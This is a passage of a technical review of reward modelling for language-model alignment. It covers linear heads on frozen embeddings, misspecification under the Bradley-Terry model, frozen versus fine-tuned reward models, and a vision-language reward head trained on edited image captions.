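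KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted preference probability).

With unlimited data, the MLE therefore gives the preference probabilities in the model class that are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. If the class contains the true probabilities, the minimum divergence is zero and the MLE recovers them for the pairs in the data. Otherwise, the fitted probabilities depend on how often each pair appears, because the MLE favors accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

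In the length example, the minimum is 0.253. The limiting weight is 0.40 if 75% of the training prompts are thorough, 0 if half are, and −0.40 if 25% are. The preferences are the same in all three cases, and only the choice of prompts differs.

At the limit, the gaps between true and predicted probabilities also average to zero when weighted by any feature of the difference vectors. A developer who checks for misfit using only the head's features will therefore find none. Detecting it requires another quantity, such as the prompt type or a product of two features.

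Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear heads on frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct embeddings, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all the heads on the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a Skywork reward model. Accuracy was 74.0% after training on HH-RLHF, 74.8% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% on SHP and 82.2% on UltraFeedback. The choice of training comparisons therefore matters even when the features are identical. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of misspecification, because the datasets also differ in what their annotators valued, with HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasising safety. Coverage alone does not explain the ranking either, because by Pukdee and colleagues' measure SHP covered the test pairs better than UltraFeedback's own training set.

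### Estimation error and the approximation floor

Let w° be the head closest to the truth in this KL sense. For a comparison with difference vector z, the error in the fitted reward gap splits into two parts:

ŵ · z − true gap = (ŵ − w°) · z + (w° · z − true gap).

The first part is estimation error, which more comparisons reduce. Zhu and colleagues' proof bounds it at the same rate as before if w° is the closest head for the pairs compared. At w°, the average gradient is zero or points so that moving to any other allowed head cannot lower the expected loss. Only label noise can then move ŵ away from w°, and the rest of the proof still holds. The confidence ellipsoid is a valid confidence set for w° instead of a true head.

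The second part is the approximation floor, which does not depend on the number of labels. In the length example, the limiting head predicts a gap of 0.80 on every prompt, while the true gaps are 2 and −2. Its root-mean-square error is 1.74, compared with 2 for a head of all zeros fitted to no data.

Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound of this form for general reward classes when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model but the true reward may lie outside the class. Their bound on the mean squared error over pairs from a test distribution has three terms. The first is an estimation term that shrinks as n grows, the second is the floor on the test pairs, and the third is proportional to the squared error of the best model's predicted probabilities. The first and third terms are divided by a measure of how well the training comparisons cover the test pairs, so both grow when coverage is poor.

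The third term is unnecessary for a linear head with a capped length. It comes from a step that allows the expected loss to fall as one moves from the best model towards the fitted one, which cannot happen in a convex class such as this one.

### From reward error to policy loss

An error in the reward matters only as far as it changes the policy. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that some linear reward is within ε of the true reward for every prompt and response. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, they bound the policy's loss by a quantity of order

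Λ √(d/n) + 2ε,

where Λ is large when the comparisons cover some direction poorly. For the length example, the smallest possible ε is 1, so the floor of 2ε equals the largest possible loss.

In other cases the floor of 2ε is too low, because the MLE need not converge to the linear reward that is within ε of the truth. For example, one prompt might have three responses with a single feature equal to 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards of 0.1, 0 and 1. The head w = 1 is within 0.1 of the true reward for every response, so 2ε is 0.2. If the data compares only the first two responses, the MLE converges to w = −1, because the response with the larger feature has the smaller true reward. The greedy rule then picks the first response and loses 0.9. Nika and colleagues restrict estimated rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which would give w = 0 and leave the policy at its reference. With a uniform reference,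 the loss is still 0.63.

The bound in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the learned reward r̂ itself. If the policy class can represent the best policy for r̂, the loss in KL-penalised value is at most

max over y, y′ of [(r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))].

To derive it, Shi and colleagues write the loss as the average of this bracket minus a KL divergence, with y drawn from the optimal policy and y′ from the learned one. Dropping the divergence and replacing the average with the maximum gives the bound. The bound includes estimation error as well as misspecification, and constant offsets cancel. In the length example, the limiting bound is 1.20 on thorough prompts and 2.80 on brief ones, while the actual losses approach 0 and 2 as the KL penalty vanishes. The bound can therefore be far from zero even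 where the head makes the right choice.

Shi and colleagues also note that a misspecified reward with the highest likelihood need not lead to the best policy. The likelihood weights errors by how often each pair appears in the data, whereas a policy's value depends on the responses it produces. Suppose the KL penalty has weight 1 and the reference policy picks each length equally often. The best length weight for the penalised objective is then 0.50, rather than the maximum-likelihood weight of 0.40. Using 0.50 raises the policy's value only from 0.116 to 0.120, while a policy that distinguishes the two prompt types reaches 0.434, so almost all the loss comes from the missing feature.

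Direct preference optimisation (DPO) may avoid that loss. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using β log(π/π₀) in place of a separate reward, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. Shi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO finds the optimal policy whenever the policy class contains it, even if the reward class is too small for ordinary RLHF to find it. In the length example, a policy network that can adapt its answers to the prompt type would learn to give brief answers to brief prompts.

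DPO's advantage comes from its larger model class. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in (t, l), DPO has the same single usable weight and reaches the same 0.40. Fresh comparisons from the current policy would not change this, although Shi and colleagues construct another case in which such comparisons help.

Their experiment with GPT-2 Large agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. They froze the reward model except for its last block and head, and online DPO then outperformed RLHF. But the reward model also had limited training data, so misspecification may not have been the only cause.

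### Embeddings that are nearly the same

A linear head also cannot express a strong preference between two responses whose embeddings are very close. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward gap is at most the length of the head times the distance between the embeddings. With a head of length 10 and a distance of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so the preference probability is at most 52.5%.

People can easily have a strong preference between two responses with nearly identical embeddings. Suppose two 200-token responses differ only in one wrong digit, and the embedding averages the hidden states. If the hidden state of that token differs by 2 and the others barely change, the embeddings are 0.01 apart. If 90% of people prefer the correct response, the true reward gap is 2.2, and the head's weight vector would need a norm of at least 220 to reproduce it.

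Allowing longer heads weakens the estimation bound. With embeddings of length at most 1, raising the cap from 10 to 220 raises the largest possible reward gap from 20 to 440, which makes the bound's curvature constant vanishingly small. The large weight would also magnify irrelevant variation along the same direction in other pairs. Rescaling the embeddings does not help, because the required head length changes in inverse proportion to the distances. Two responses with identical embeddings get identical rewards from any head, linear or not.

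### How many rankings a linear head can produce

The number of features also limits which rankings a linear head can produce, even when its weights can be arbitrarily large. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) counted the rankings of n points that linear scores on d features can produce. For each pair of points, the heads that score both equally form a hyperplane through the origin. These hyperplanes divide the space of heads into cones, and all heads in one cone produce the same ranking. Four generic points in the plane have six pairs, which give six lines through the origin and 12 cones, so linear heads can produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings.

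For generic points, the count Q(n, d) follows a recurrence:

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n Q(n, d − 1),

starting from Q(2, d) = 2 and Q(n, 1) = 2. Cover's stated condition for the plane, that no three points lie on a line, is slightly too weak. The corners of a square satisfy it, but opposite sides are parallel, so only four of the lines are distinct and there are only eight rankings.

The positions of the points determine which rankings are possible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, its score is a weighted average of theirs, so no linear head can rank it first or last. A response there could never be the greedy choice, however much people liked it.

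When the points far outnumber the features, a linear head can be limited to a small fraction of the possible rankings. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) give the example of seven points in three dimensions, where a linear head can produce only 352 of the 5,040 rankings. They also study the output layer of the language model Pythia 70M, which ranks 50,304 tokens using 512 features. After one more training step, the layer could no longer produce any of the full rankings they had sampled from the original.

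A linear head on d features can rank n generic points in any order when d is at least n − 1. With 4,096 features, a reward model could therefore rank up to 4,097 responses to one prompt in any order, far more than people ever compare.

Linear heads cannot express every preference because all prompts share one head. In the length example, a head can rank the two responses correctly for either type of prompt, but no single head can do so for both. More generally, people could choose between two responses to each of 50,000 prompts in 2^50,000 ways. With 4,096 features, Cover's related count of separable labellings implies that linear heads can reproduce only about 2^20,400 of them. Human preferences are far from arbitrary, however, so a linear head can still succeed on real data if the pretrained features vary across prompts in the same way as preferences do.

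### Preferences that no reward can express

Richer features help only if some reward function explains the preferences. Suppose people choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. No three rewards can reproduce this cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model can't fit these preferences with any features. With equal numbers of each comparison, the MLE gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

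The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds around every cycle to sum to zero, and preferences can violate this without being circular. For example, the log-odds might be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. A majority prefers A to each alternative, yet with equal sampling the fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The fit puts B first because B beats C by a large margin. If most comparisons were between A and B, it would put A first. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for weak preferences, the fitted rewards are a least-squares approximation to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it is sampled. This approximation discards the cyclic part of the log-odds.

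Pukdee and colleagues tested this kind of failure on synthetic data. They started with preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, then altered them so that no reward could reproduce them, without changing the closest reward. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the altered ones. The fitted reward approached the same target in both cases.

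Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, but caution that it may fail when someone creates the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Dependence alone does not prove that the model fails. However, edited pairs are also likely to have nearly identical embeddings, which is a second reason a linear head may struggle with them.

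Disagreement between annotators can look like a missing feature. In the length example, the pooled labels would be the same if t described the annotator instead of the prompt, with 75% of annotators preferring long answers and 25% preferring short ones. The prediction of 69% would be correct for a randomly chosen annotator, and no feature of the prompt or response could improve on it.

Held-out log-loss can help tell these cases apart. When t describes the prompt, adding t·l lowers the expected loss from 0.619 to 0.365, the minimum for those labels. In the 70% cycle, the loss stays at 0.693 whatever features the head uses, although a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.611.

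## Frozen heads compared with fine-tuned reward models

The approximation floor is hard to compute for real embeddings because nobody knows the true reward. A developer can roughly estimate it by fine-tuning the same backbone on the same comparisons. If the fine-tuned model predicts held-out choices much better, label noise cannot explain all of the frozen head's errors. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for three amounts of data.

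### One backbone and three amounts of data

Yang and colleagues used gemma-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter chat model, as their backbone and took their training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection. The appendix does not name the backbone for the run with 8,000 pairs, but that run's scores are consistent with gemma-2b-it. The fine-tuned baseline adapts the backbone with LoRA at rank 32. GRM, the method they propose, also adapts the backbone but adds a loss on text generation.

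| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
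| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The Unified-Feedback column uses 8,000 held-out pairs from the training distribution. HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers. Both differ from the training data in their prompts and responses.

With 8,000 training pairs, the frozen head beats the fine-tuned model by 3.7 points on HHH Alignment and ties with it on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning damaged the pretrained features, but HHH Alignment has only 221 test pairs, so the lead is about eight pairs, or roughly one standard error. With 40,000 or more training pairs, the fine-tuned model leads on all three tests, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its larger number of trainable parameters.

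The frozen head's accuracy on Unified-Feedback is 63.9% with 40,000 training pairs and 63.8% with 400,000, although ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would make a linear head's confidence widths about 3.2 times narrower. The fine-tuned model reaches 72.1% on the same test pairs, so noisy test labels don't explain why the frozen head stops improving. The 8-point gap between the models must come from the features, how the head reads them, or how it was trained.

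Two details make it hard to attribute the frozen head's poor accuracy to the features alone. The main text describes the head as nonlinear, while the appendix gives every baseline a linear head. The appendix also lists one learning rate, 0.00001, for all models. In the smallest run, two passes over 8,000 pairs in batches of 16 give 1,000 steps. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step at most, and the rate decays during training, so no weight can have moved much more than 0.005. Linear heads usually start from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the frozen head may have been badly undertrained. Undertraining is a weaker explanation for the largest run, which had 50,000 steps and was no more accurate than the run with 5,000.

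### How a random head can distort features

The idea that fine-tuning damages features comes from image classification. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse a model f(x) = w · Bx, where x is the raw input, the matrix B produces the features and w is the head. They use squared error. For a preference pair whose raw inputs differ by z, a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes B by a multiple of

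(1 − p) w zᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The features therefore change only for inputs with a component along some training z. How they change depends on w, which is random at the start.

Suppose a model has one feature, b · x, with b = (1, 1), and the true output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The training inputs vary only in x₁. If b is frozen, the model learns the weight w = 2 on that feature, which gives the correct coefficients for both x₁ and x₂.

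Fine-tuning from w = 0 with very small steps keeps w² − b₁² at −1 and stops when w b₁ = 2, which gives w ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The weight b₂ stays at 1, so the model predicts an effect of 1.25 for x₂ instead of 2. The training error is zero in both cases. If training had started from w = 2, the error would have been zero at once and the features would not have changed.

Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a linear head on frozen features across ten image datasets. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 83% to 85% on data from the training distribution but lowered it from 66% to 59% on shifted data. Fitting the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model was 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the training distribution and 10 points more accurate on shifted data. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. These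 results suggest fitting the head before fine-tuning the whole model.

Their theory compares fine-tuning with frozen heads on the assumption that some head on features close to the pretrained ones gives the right output, so the approximation floor is close to zero. In their experiments, fine-tuning also performed better on shifted data when the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was small. The 8-point gap on Unified-Feedback suggests that Gemma's features are far from perfect for predicting preferences. Fine-tuning could then distort useful features and still perform better overall, because it also adds missing ones.

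### What GRM's regulariser does

GRM keeps the layer that predicts the next token and trains it alongside the reward head, on the same hidden states. Its total loss is

(1 − α) × (Bradley-Terry loss) + α × (text loss), with α = 0.01.

In the version that worked best, the text loss is −log sigmoid(β log π(y | x)), where y is the preferred response, π is the language model's probability for it and β = 0.1. For a response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1, this loss is about 10, almost exactly β times the ordinary next-token loss. An update that makes the hidden states useless for predicting the preferred response therefore raises the total loss. The hidden states can still change, because the prediction layer is trained too.

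GRM's results only partly support the distortion account. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning on HHH Alignment is 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000. If distortion were harmful only when data is scarce, this lead should have shrunk as the data grew. GRM also outperforms ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data, where distortion should matter least. Its text loss adds a training signal about preferred responses, which could help for reasons other than reducing distortion. Fitting the reward head first and then unfreezing the backbone would be a more direct test, but none of Yang and colleagues' comparisons with the frozen head includes such a run.

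### Better on chat, worse on reasoning

*Less is Enough* (2026), a paper on synthetic training data, provides a comparison with more detail about where fine-tuning helps. It reports reward models trained on data from seven generation methods, once with only the head trained and once with LoRA. The test is RewardBench, which has four parts. Averaging the reported scores over the seven datasets gives:

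| RewardBench part | Head only (%) | LoRA (%) | Datasets on which LoRA is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 76.4 | 87.5 | 7 of 7 |
| Chat-Hard | 68.6 | 66.9 | 1 of 7 |
| Safety | 66.6 | 65.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Reasoning | 70.7 | 64.2 | 0 of 7 |
| Average of the four | 70.6 | 71.1 | 5 of 7 |

The overall averages are nearly equal, but they hide large and opposite changes. LoRA gains 11 points on Chat and loses more than 6 on Reasoning. *Less is Enough* describes LoRA as consistently better across the subsets, which its own tables contradict. (The last row uses averages recomputed from the four parts, because the printed LoRA average for one dataset duplicates another's.)

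Distortion would produce this pattern if the synthetic pairs resemble everyday chat more than mathematics and code. So would overfitting to the style of the synthetic responses. For the paper's own dataset, the head scored 74.8% overall and LoRA scored 76.2%, so a developer who looked only at the overall scores would choose LoRA and lose 10 points on Reasoning.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains Llama reward models on HelpSteer3 with labels from a weaker model, freezes them, and then fits the same kind of linear head on each with the original preference labels. One training method, ANCHOR, keeps the representations close to the pretrained ones. Compared with heads on features from ordinary training, heads on ANCHOR's features were more accurate by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. Ordinary training had therefore made preferences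 harder to predict with a linear head. This effect could be smaller when the reward models are trained on human labels instead of a weaker model's.

### Few labels and noisy labels

A frozen head should do best when the labels carry little information. Sun and colleagues varied the number and accuracy of labels in *Reusing Embeddings*, their study of reward models on stored Gemma-2B embeddings. For each prompt from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a language model wrote ten responses, and an existing reward model chose between the two responses in randomly selected pairs. The number of pairs ranged from 500 to 10,000. About 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of the labels were wrong, with more mistakes when the two responses were similar in quality.

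The embedding-based models used nonlinear heads. One was a three-layer neural network with just under 0.6 million weights, and the other was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Both used 2,048 features. They were compared with GPT-2 and a LoRA-tuned Gemma-2B. With few preference pairs or very noisy labels, the embedding-based models matched or beat the tuned Gemma, and their results varied less between runs. With plentiful and accurate labels, they fell behind on helpfulness data.

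Noisy labels have nearly the same effect as having fewer labels. Random flips at a rate q multiply the statistical error by 1/(1 − 2q), so the number of labels needed for a given precision grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is 100 at a 45% error rate and 1.23 at 5%, so 10,000 labels at 45% provide about as much information as 120 labels at 5%. This is only a rough guide here, since the simulated mistakes were concentrated on close pairs.

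The embedding-based models also beat GPT-2 in every setting, but GPT-2 is a much weaker network than Gemma-2B, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training the backbone from the quality of the backbone. The comparison with the tuned Gemma is the fair test of freezing.

Sun and colleagues concede that end-to-end training has usually won in deep learning, and that cheaper computing may make their approach obsolete.

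### What a nonlinear head gains and costs

A nonlinear head, such as a neural network, could express the reward in the length example. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove how fast such a head can learn. They assume that the true reward is some smooth function of the embedding, not necessarily a linear one. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a capped KL divergence, shrinks like

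n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)).

Here β is roughly how many bounded derivatives the reward has, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when near-certain comparisons are rarer. The theorem also requires that the network be sparse and of suitable size, and that training come close to the lowest possible loss.

With d = 2,048, β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −4/2,052, so halving the bound for the nonlinear head would take about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many comparisons. With 20 features, it would take 64 times as many. For a well-specified linear head, the excess loss is proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of comparisons halves it.

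The theorem holds for every smooth function of 2,048 variables, including ones that look nothing like human preferences. In practice, small networks trained on embeddings work with 10,000 comparisons, presumably because the true reward is much simpler than the worst case. The theorem therefore shows that a nonlinear head can learn any smooth reward the embedding determines with enough data, but it gives no useful estimate of how much data that is.

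One-sided comparisons are also a problem for the nonlinear head. Converting the bound on probabilities into one on reward gaps introduces a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), which plays the same role as 1/γ for the linear head. A developer who uses the nonlinear head also loses the ellipsoid, which gives the linear head a simple confidence width for each direction.

The same study improved coverage without changing the features by comparing responses to different prompts instead of responses to the same prompt. In its experiments with 40,000 simulated labels, this produced better reward models, and the gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. This may be partly because features of the prompt no longer cancel in the difference vector, so the data covers more directions. However, the labels came from reward models, which can score any two texts. People may find it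 much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

### A linear head against a tuned GPT-2

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use linear rewards to generate artificial preference pairs while limiting what the output can reveal about any one record. To justify using linear rewards, they compared a linear model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic HH. The linear model ranked 66% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-2 ranked 62% correctly.

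The frozen and fine-tuned models used different encoders. Gao and Yang take their embeddings by default from BGE-large, which was built to represent whole sentences, while GPT-2 was built to predict the next token. The 4-point lead could come entirely from the better encoder. A fair test would fine-tune BGE-large or fit a linear head on frozen GPT-2 features.

Gao and Yang also do not specify which steps of the full method they used in the linear model that reached 66%. The full method projects the embeddings onto 20 directions, sorts the comparisons into five clusters, and adds noise while fitting a head for each cluster. If the tested model used only 20 directions, its estimation error with 160,800 comparisons would be tiny, and almost all of its remaining error would come from the features and the labels.

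*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports 58–62% accuracy for linear heads on the same dataset with recent Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. It argues that these heads are close to the limit because annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. However, 63% agreement is consistent with a highest possible accuracy anywhere from 63% to 75.5%. The maximum is 63% if annotators are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 75.5% if every pair splits them 75.5% to 24.5%. A frozen head at 60% may therefore still have a lot to gain from better features.

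### When more data favours fine-tuning

The results so far fit a simple model of the squared error in the reward gap. For a linear head with 2,000 features and true gaps near zero, the estimation error is about 4d/n, or 8,000/n. Suppose the floor is 0.5. Suppose also that fine-tuning removes the floor but behaves as if it had 10,000 parameters. The two errors are then

0.5 + 8,000/n for the frozen head and 40,000/n for the fine-tuned model.

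| Comparisons | Frozen head | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 64,000 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 400,000 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The frozen head is better than the fine-tuned model below 64,000 comparisons and worse above that. Label noise raises this crossing point because it increases the estimation errors but not the frozen head's error floor. If 30% of the labels flip at random, the crossing point rises by a factor of 6.25, to 400,000. This matches the finding that frozen embeddings compare best with fine-tuned models when labels are noisy and fall behind as labels become cleaner.

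In practice, the point at which fine-tuning overtakes a frozen backbone varies widely and often comes much earlier. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning was already ahead on in-distribution data with 8,000 pairs, and it took the lead on HHH Alignment somewhere between 8,000 and 40,000. *Less is Enough* also trained a toxicity classifier with only about 200 toxic examples. LoRA scored 62.6 in area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 49.1 for the frozen backbone, and full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA. A pretrained network can evidently adapt usefully from very few examples, so its number of trainable weights is a poor guide to how much data it needs. Backbone size also matters. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), full fine-tuning matches a linear head on one vision-language benchmark only at 8 billion parameters and above.

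A frozen head can score poorly because it had too few training examples, even when its features contain the relevant information. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) found that a fully fine-tuned model beat linear heads on frozen Qwen3 features on every benchmark, and concluded that the linear heads miss relevant information. But for the 4-billion-parameter model, each head used 92,160 features from all layers combined, and the cutoff for training a head on one type of instruction was 100 examples. With so many more features than examples, a head can fit almost any labels perfectly, and estimation error alone could explain a poor score on new data.

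A learning curve helps to show whether more labels would improve a linear head on frozen features. A developer can fit the head on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons, tuning the regularisation each time. If held-out accuracy is still rising, more labels should help. If it has levelled off well below what a fine-tuned model reaches on the same pairs, more labels will mostly narrow the confidence set, and the developer needs different features or a nonlinear head.

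## A vision-language reward head trained without human preference labels

When a linear head on frozen features stops improving, a developer can take the embedding from another layer or train on another kind of comparison. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* tries both. Yueying Li, Jingxuan Fan and colleagues put a linear head on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text as input. They train the head on pairs that a short program creates by editing image captions, so no annotator chooses between responses.

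### Pairs made by editing captions

The frozen network takes an image, a prompt and a response together as input. The embedding is the average of one layer's hidden states over the response tokens. For the two-billion-parameter (2B) network, the embedding has 2,048 features, so the head has 2,048 weights.

The preferred response is a human-written caption from PixMo, a public collection, and the rejected response is usually an altered copy. For example, "a red fence" becomes "a blue fence", while the author, length and style stay the same. In the 15,000-pair version of the data, half the edits change one such word and 15% change many. The rest splice in the end of another caption, shuffle and drop sentences, or substitute the caption of another image.

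Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares every original with every rejected caption in the batch:

L = (1/64) Σ_i Σ_j log(1 + exp(−β w · (h_i − k_j))), with β = 0.1.

Here h_i is the embedding of the i-th original caption and k_j is the embedding of the j-th rejected caption. Only eight of the 64 comparisons are between a caption and its own altered copy. The other 56 involve two different images, so features of the image and prompt do not cancel as they do in ordinary preference pairs.

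The altered copies matter because captions of other images mainly train the head to distinguish topics. Suppose 90% of captions are accurate on every topic. If the rejected captions come from other images, accuracy is equally common among preferred and rejected captions, so the best score doesn't depend on accuracy. If each rejected caption is instead a copy of the preferred one with its accuracy reversed, the preferred caption is the accurate one 90% of the time. The best score is then log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher for accurate captions than for inaccurate ones.

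An early experiment with full fine-tuning suggests the same conclusion. A model trained only against captions of other images ranked 99% of such pairs correctly but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, a general test of preference judgments. The untrained model, ranking responses by their log-likelihood, scored 56.3%, and a model trained on same-image edits scored 58.2%.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had found something similar for text in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. They trained reward models to rank the true continuation of a web document above other continuations in the same batch. Cutting documents in mid-sentence raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, while cutting only at sentence ends raised it by 0.8. Mid-sentence cuts left more passages from the same document in a batch, and the team attributes the difference to the harder mismatches this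 produced.

### A layer below the top

Li, Fan and colleagues trained quick heads on every layer and chose the layer with the best accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. The chosen layer was 4 layers below the top for the 2B model, 6 for the 4B, and 12 for both the 8B and 32B. The method therefore uses labelled preferences to choose the layer, and Multimodal RewardBench is not an independent test of that choice.

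Full training runs on the 4B model confirmed the choice, with a gain of 5.8 points over the top layer on five categories of that benchmark. The gain is less even on VL-RewardBench, which played no part in the selection:

| 4B head reads from | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories (%) | VL-RewardBench, hallucination (%) | VL-RewardBench, other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers below the top | 63.3 | 77.4 | 54 |
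| Top layer | 57.5 | 70.0 | 60 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. The lower layer is better at catching hallucinations (details the image does not support) and apparently worse at everything else on this benchmark. Overall, it leads by 2.1 points. On GLM-4.1V-9B, a model from another family, a lower layer gained 6.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench but only 0.4 on VL-RewardBench.

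The quick heads were also unreliable for choosing a pooling method. Last-token pooling ranked first with them at three of the four sizes, but it scored 7.5 points below averaging in the only full run that used it.

### GPT-4o and stronger comparators

Li, Fan and colleagues compare their heads mainly with GPT-4o, an old standard that *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) tested in December 2024. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide two stronger comparisons in *DT2IT-MRM*. They tested GPT-5.2 and trained a reward model with a linear head on the same 8B Qwen3-VL network, updating both the network and the head on 929,000 preference pairs.

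| Judge | Multimodal RewardBench (%) | VL-RewardBench (%) | Hallucination (%) | General (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B frozen head | 70.8 | 66.9 | 76.2 | 42.5 | 58.7 |
| 4B frozen head | 72.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 42.0 | 60.6 |
| 8B frozen head | 65.9 | 68.2 | 76.5 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| 32B frozen head | 73.3 | 72.4 | 81.0 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 72.8 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 49.1 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 52.5 | 76.7 |
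| DT2IT-MRM, 8B | 79.3 | 83.5 | 91.3 | 63.0 | 76.7 |

The last three columns are the parts of VL-RewardBench. The 32B head beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on this benchmark, or 3.6 standard errors, and the whole lead comes from hallucination pairs, which make up 60% of the benchmark. If the three parts count equally, the head scores 64.9% and GPT-4o 62.4%. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro by the same measure.

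All four heads score below chance on the general part. Its pairs are the least like checking a caption against an image, so the heads' high total scores are weak evidence that they can predict what people prefer in an ordinary answer.

DT2IT-MRM scores 15 points higher than the frozen 8B head on VL-RewardBench. It was trained on different pairs and its network was trainable, so the gap cannot be attributed to freezing alone.

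Prompting the backbone to compare two responses in words can be more accurate than using the head. On MMRB2, which covers image generation and editing as well as reasoning, the prompted 32B backbone scored 64.6%, the head 59.9% and GPT-4o 59.7%. The backbone therefore has information about these preferences that the head does not use, either because it is not linearly readable at that layer or because training on caption edits does not train the head to use it. The head needs much less compute, since it takes one pass per response and generates no text.

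On VL-RewardBench the order is reversed, at least for the 8B model. The head reaches 60.7%, while Wang, Huo and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model prompted as a judge, with the three parts weighted equally. Nearly all of that lead also comes from hallucination pairs.

### Corollary 1: the pairs set the direction

Corollary 1 describes which head a given set of comparisons produces. Take the average loss over all comparisons, add a penalty on the length of the head, and write d for the difference vector:

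F(w) = average of log(1 + exp(−β w · d)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

As with ordinary preference pairs, the gradient of the loss weights each difference vector by 1 − p, where p = sigmoid(β w · d). The penalty adds λw to the gradient and makes F strongly convex, so F has exactly one minimiser, and the gradient is zero there. Hence

w = (β/λ) × average of (1 − p) d.

The head is an average of the difference vectors, with each pair weighted in proportion to 1 − p, the probability that the head still gives to the wrong order. (The corollary also covers penalties that treat directions differently, with a matrix D in front of w.) The formula includes neither a benchmark nor a true reward. Changing the pairs changes the head, much as a misspecified MLE depends on which pairs people compare.

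Suppose one program makes edits with the difference vector (2, 1) and another with (1, 2). With β = λ = 1, the head trained on the first program's edits is about (0.47, 0.24), and the head trained on the second's is about (0.24, 0.47). On a benchmark of 60 pairs with the difference vector (1, 1), 20 with (1, −1) and 20 with (−1, 1), both heads rank 80 of the 100 pairs correctly. On a second benchmark with 60, 10 and 30 of these pairs, respectively, the first head ranks 70 correctly and the second ranks 90 correctly.

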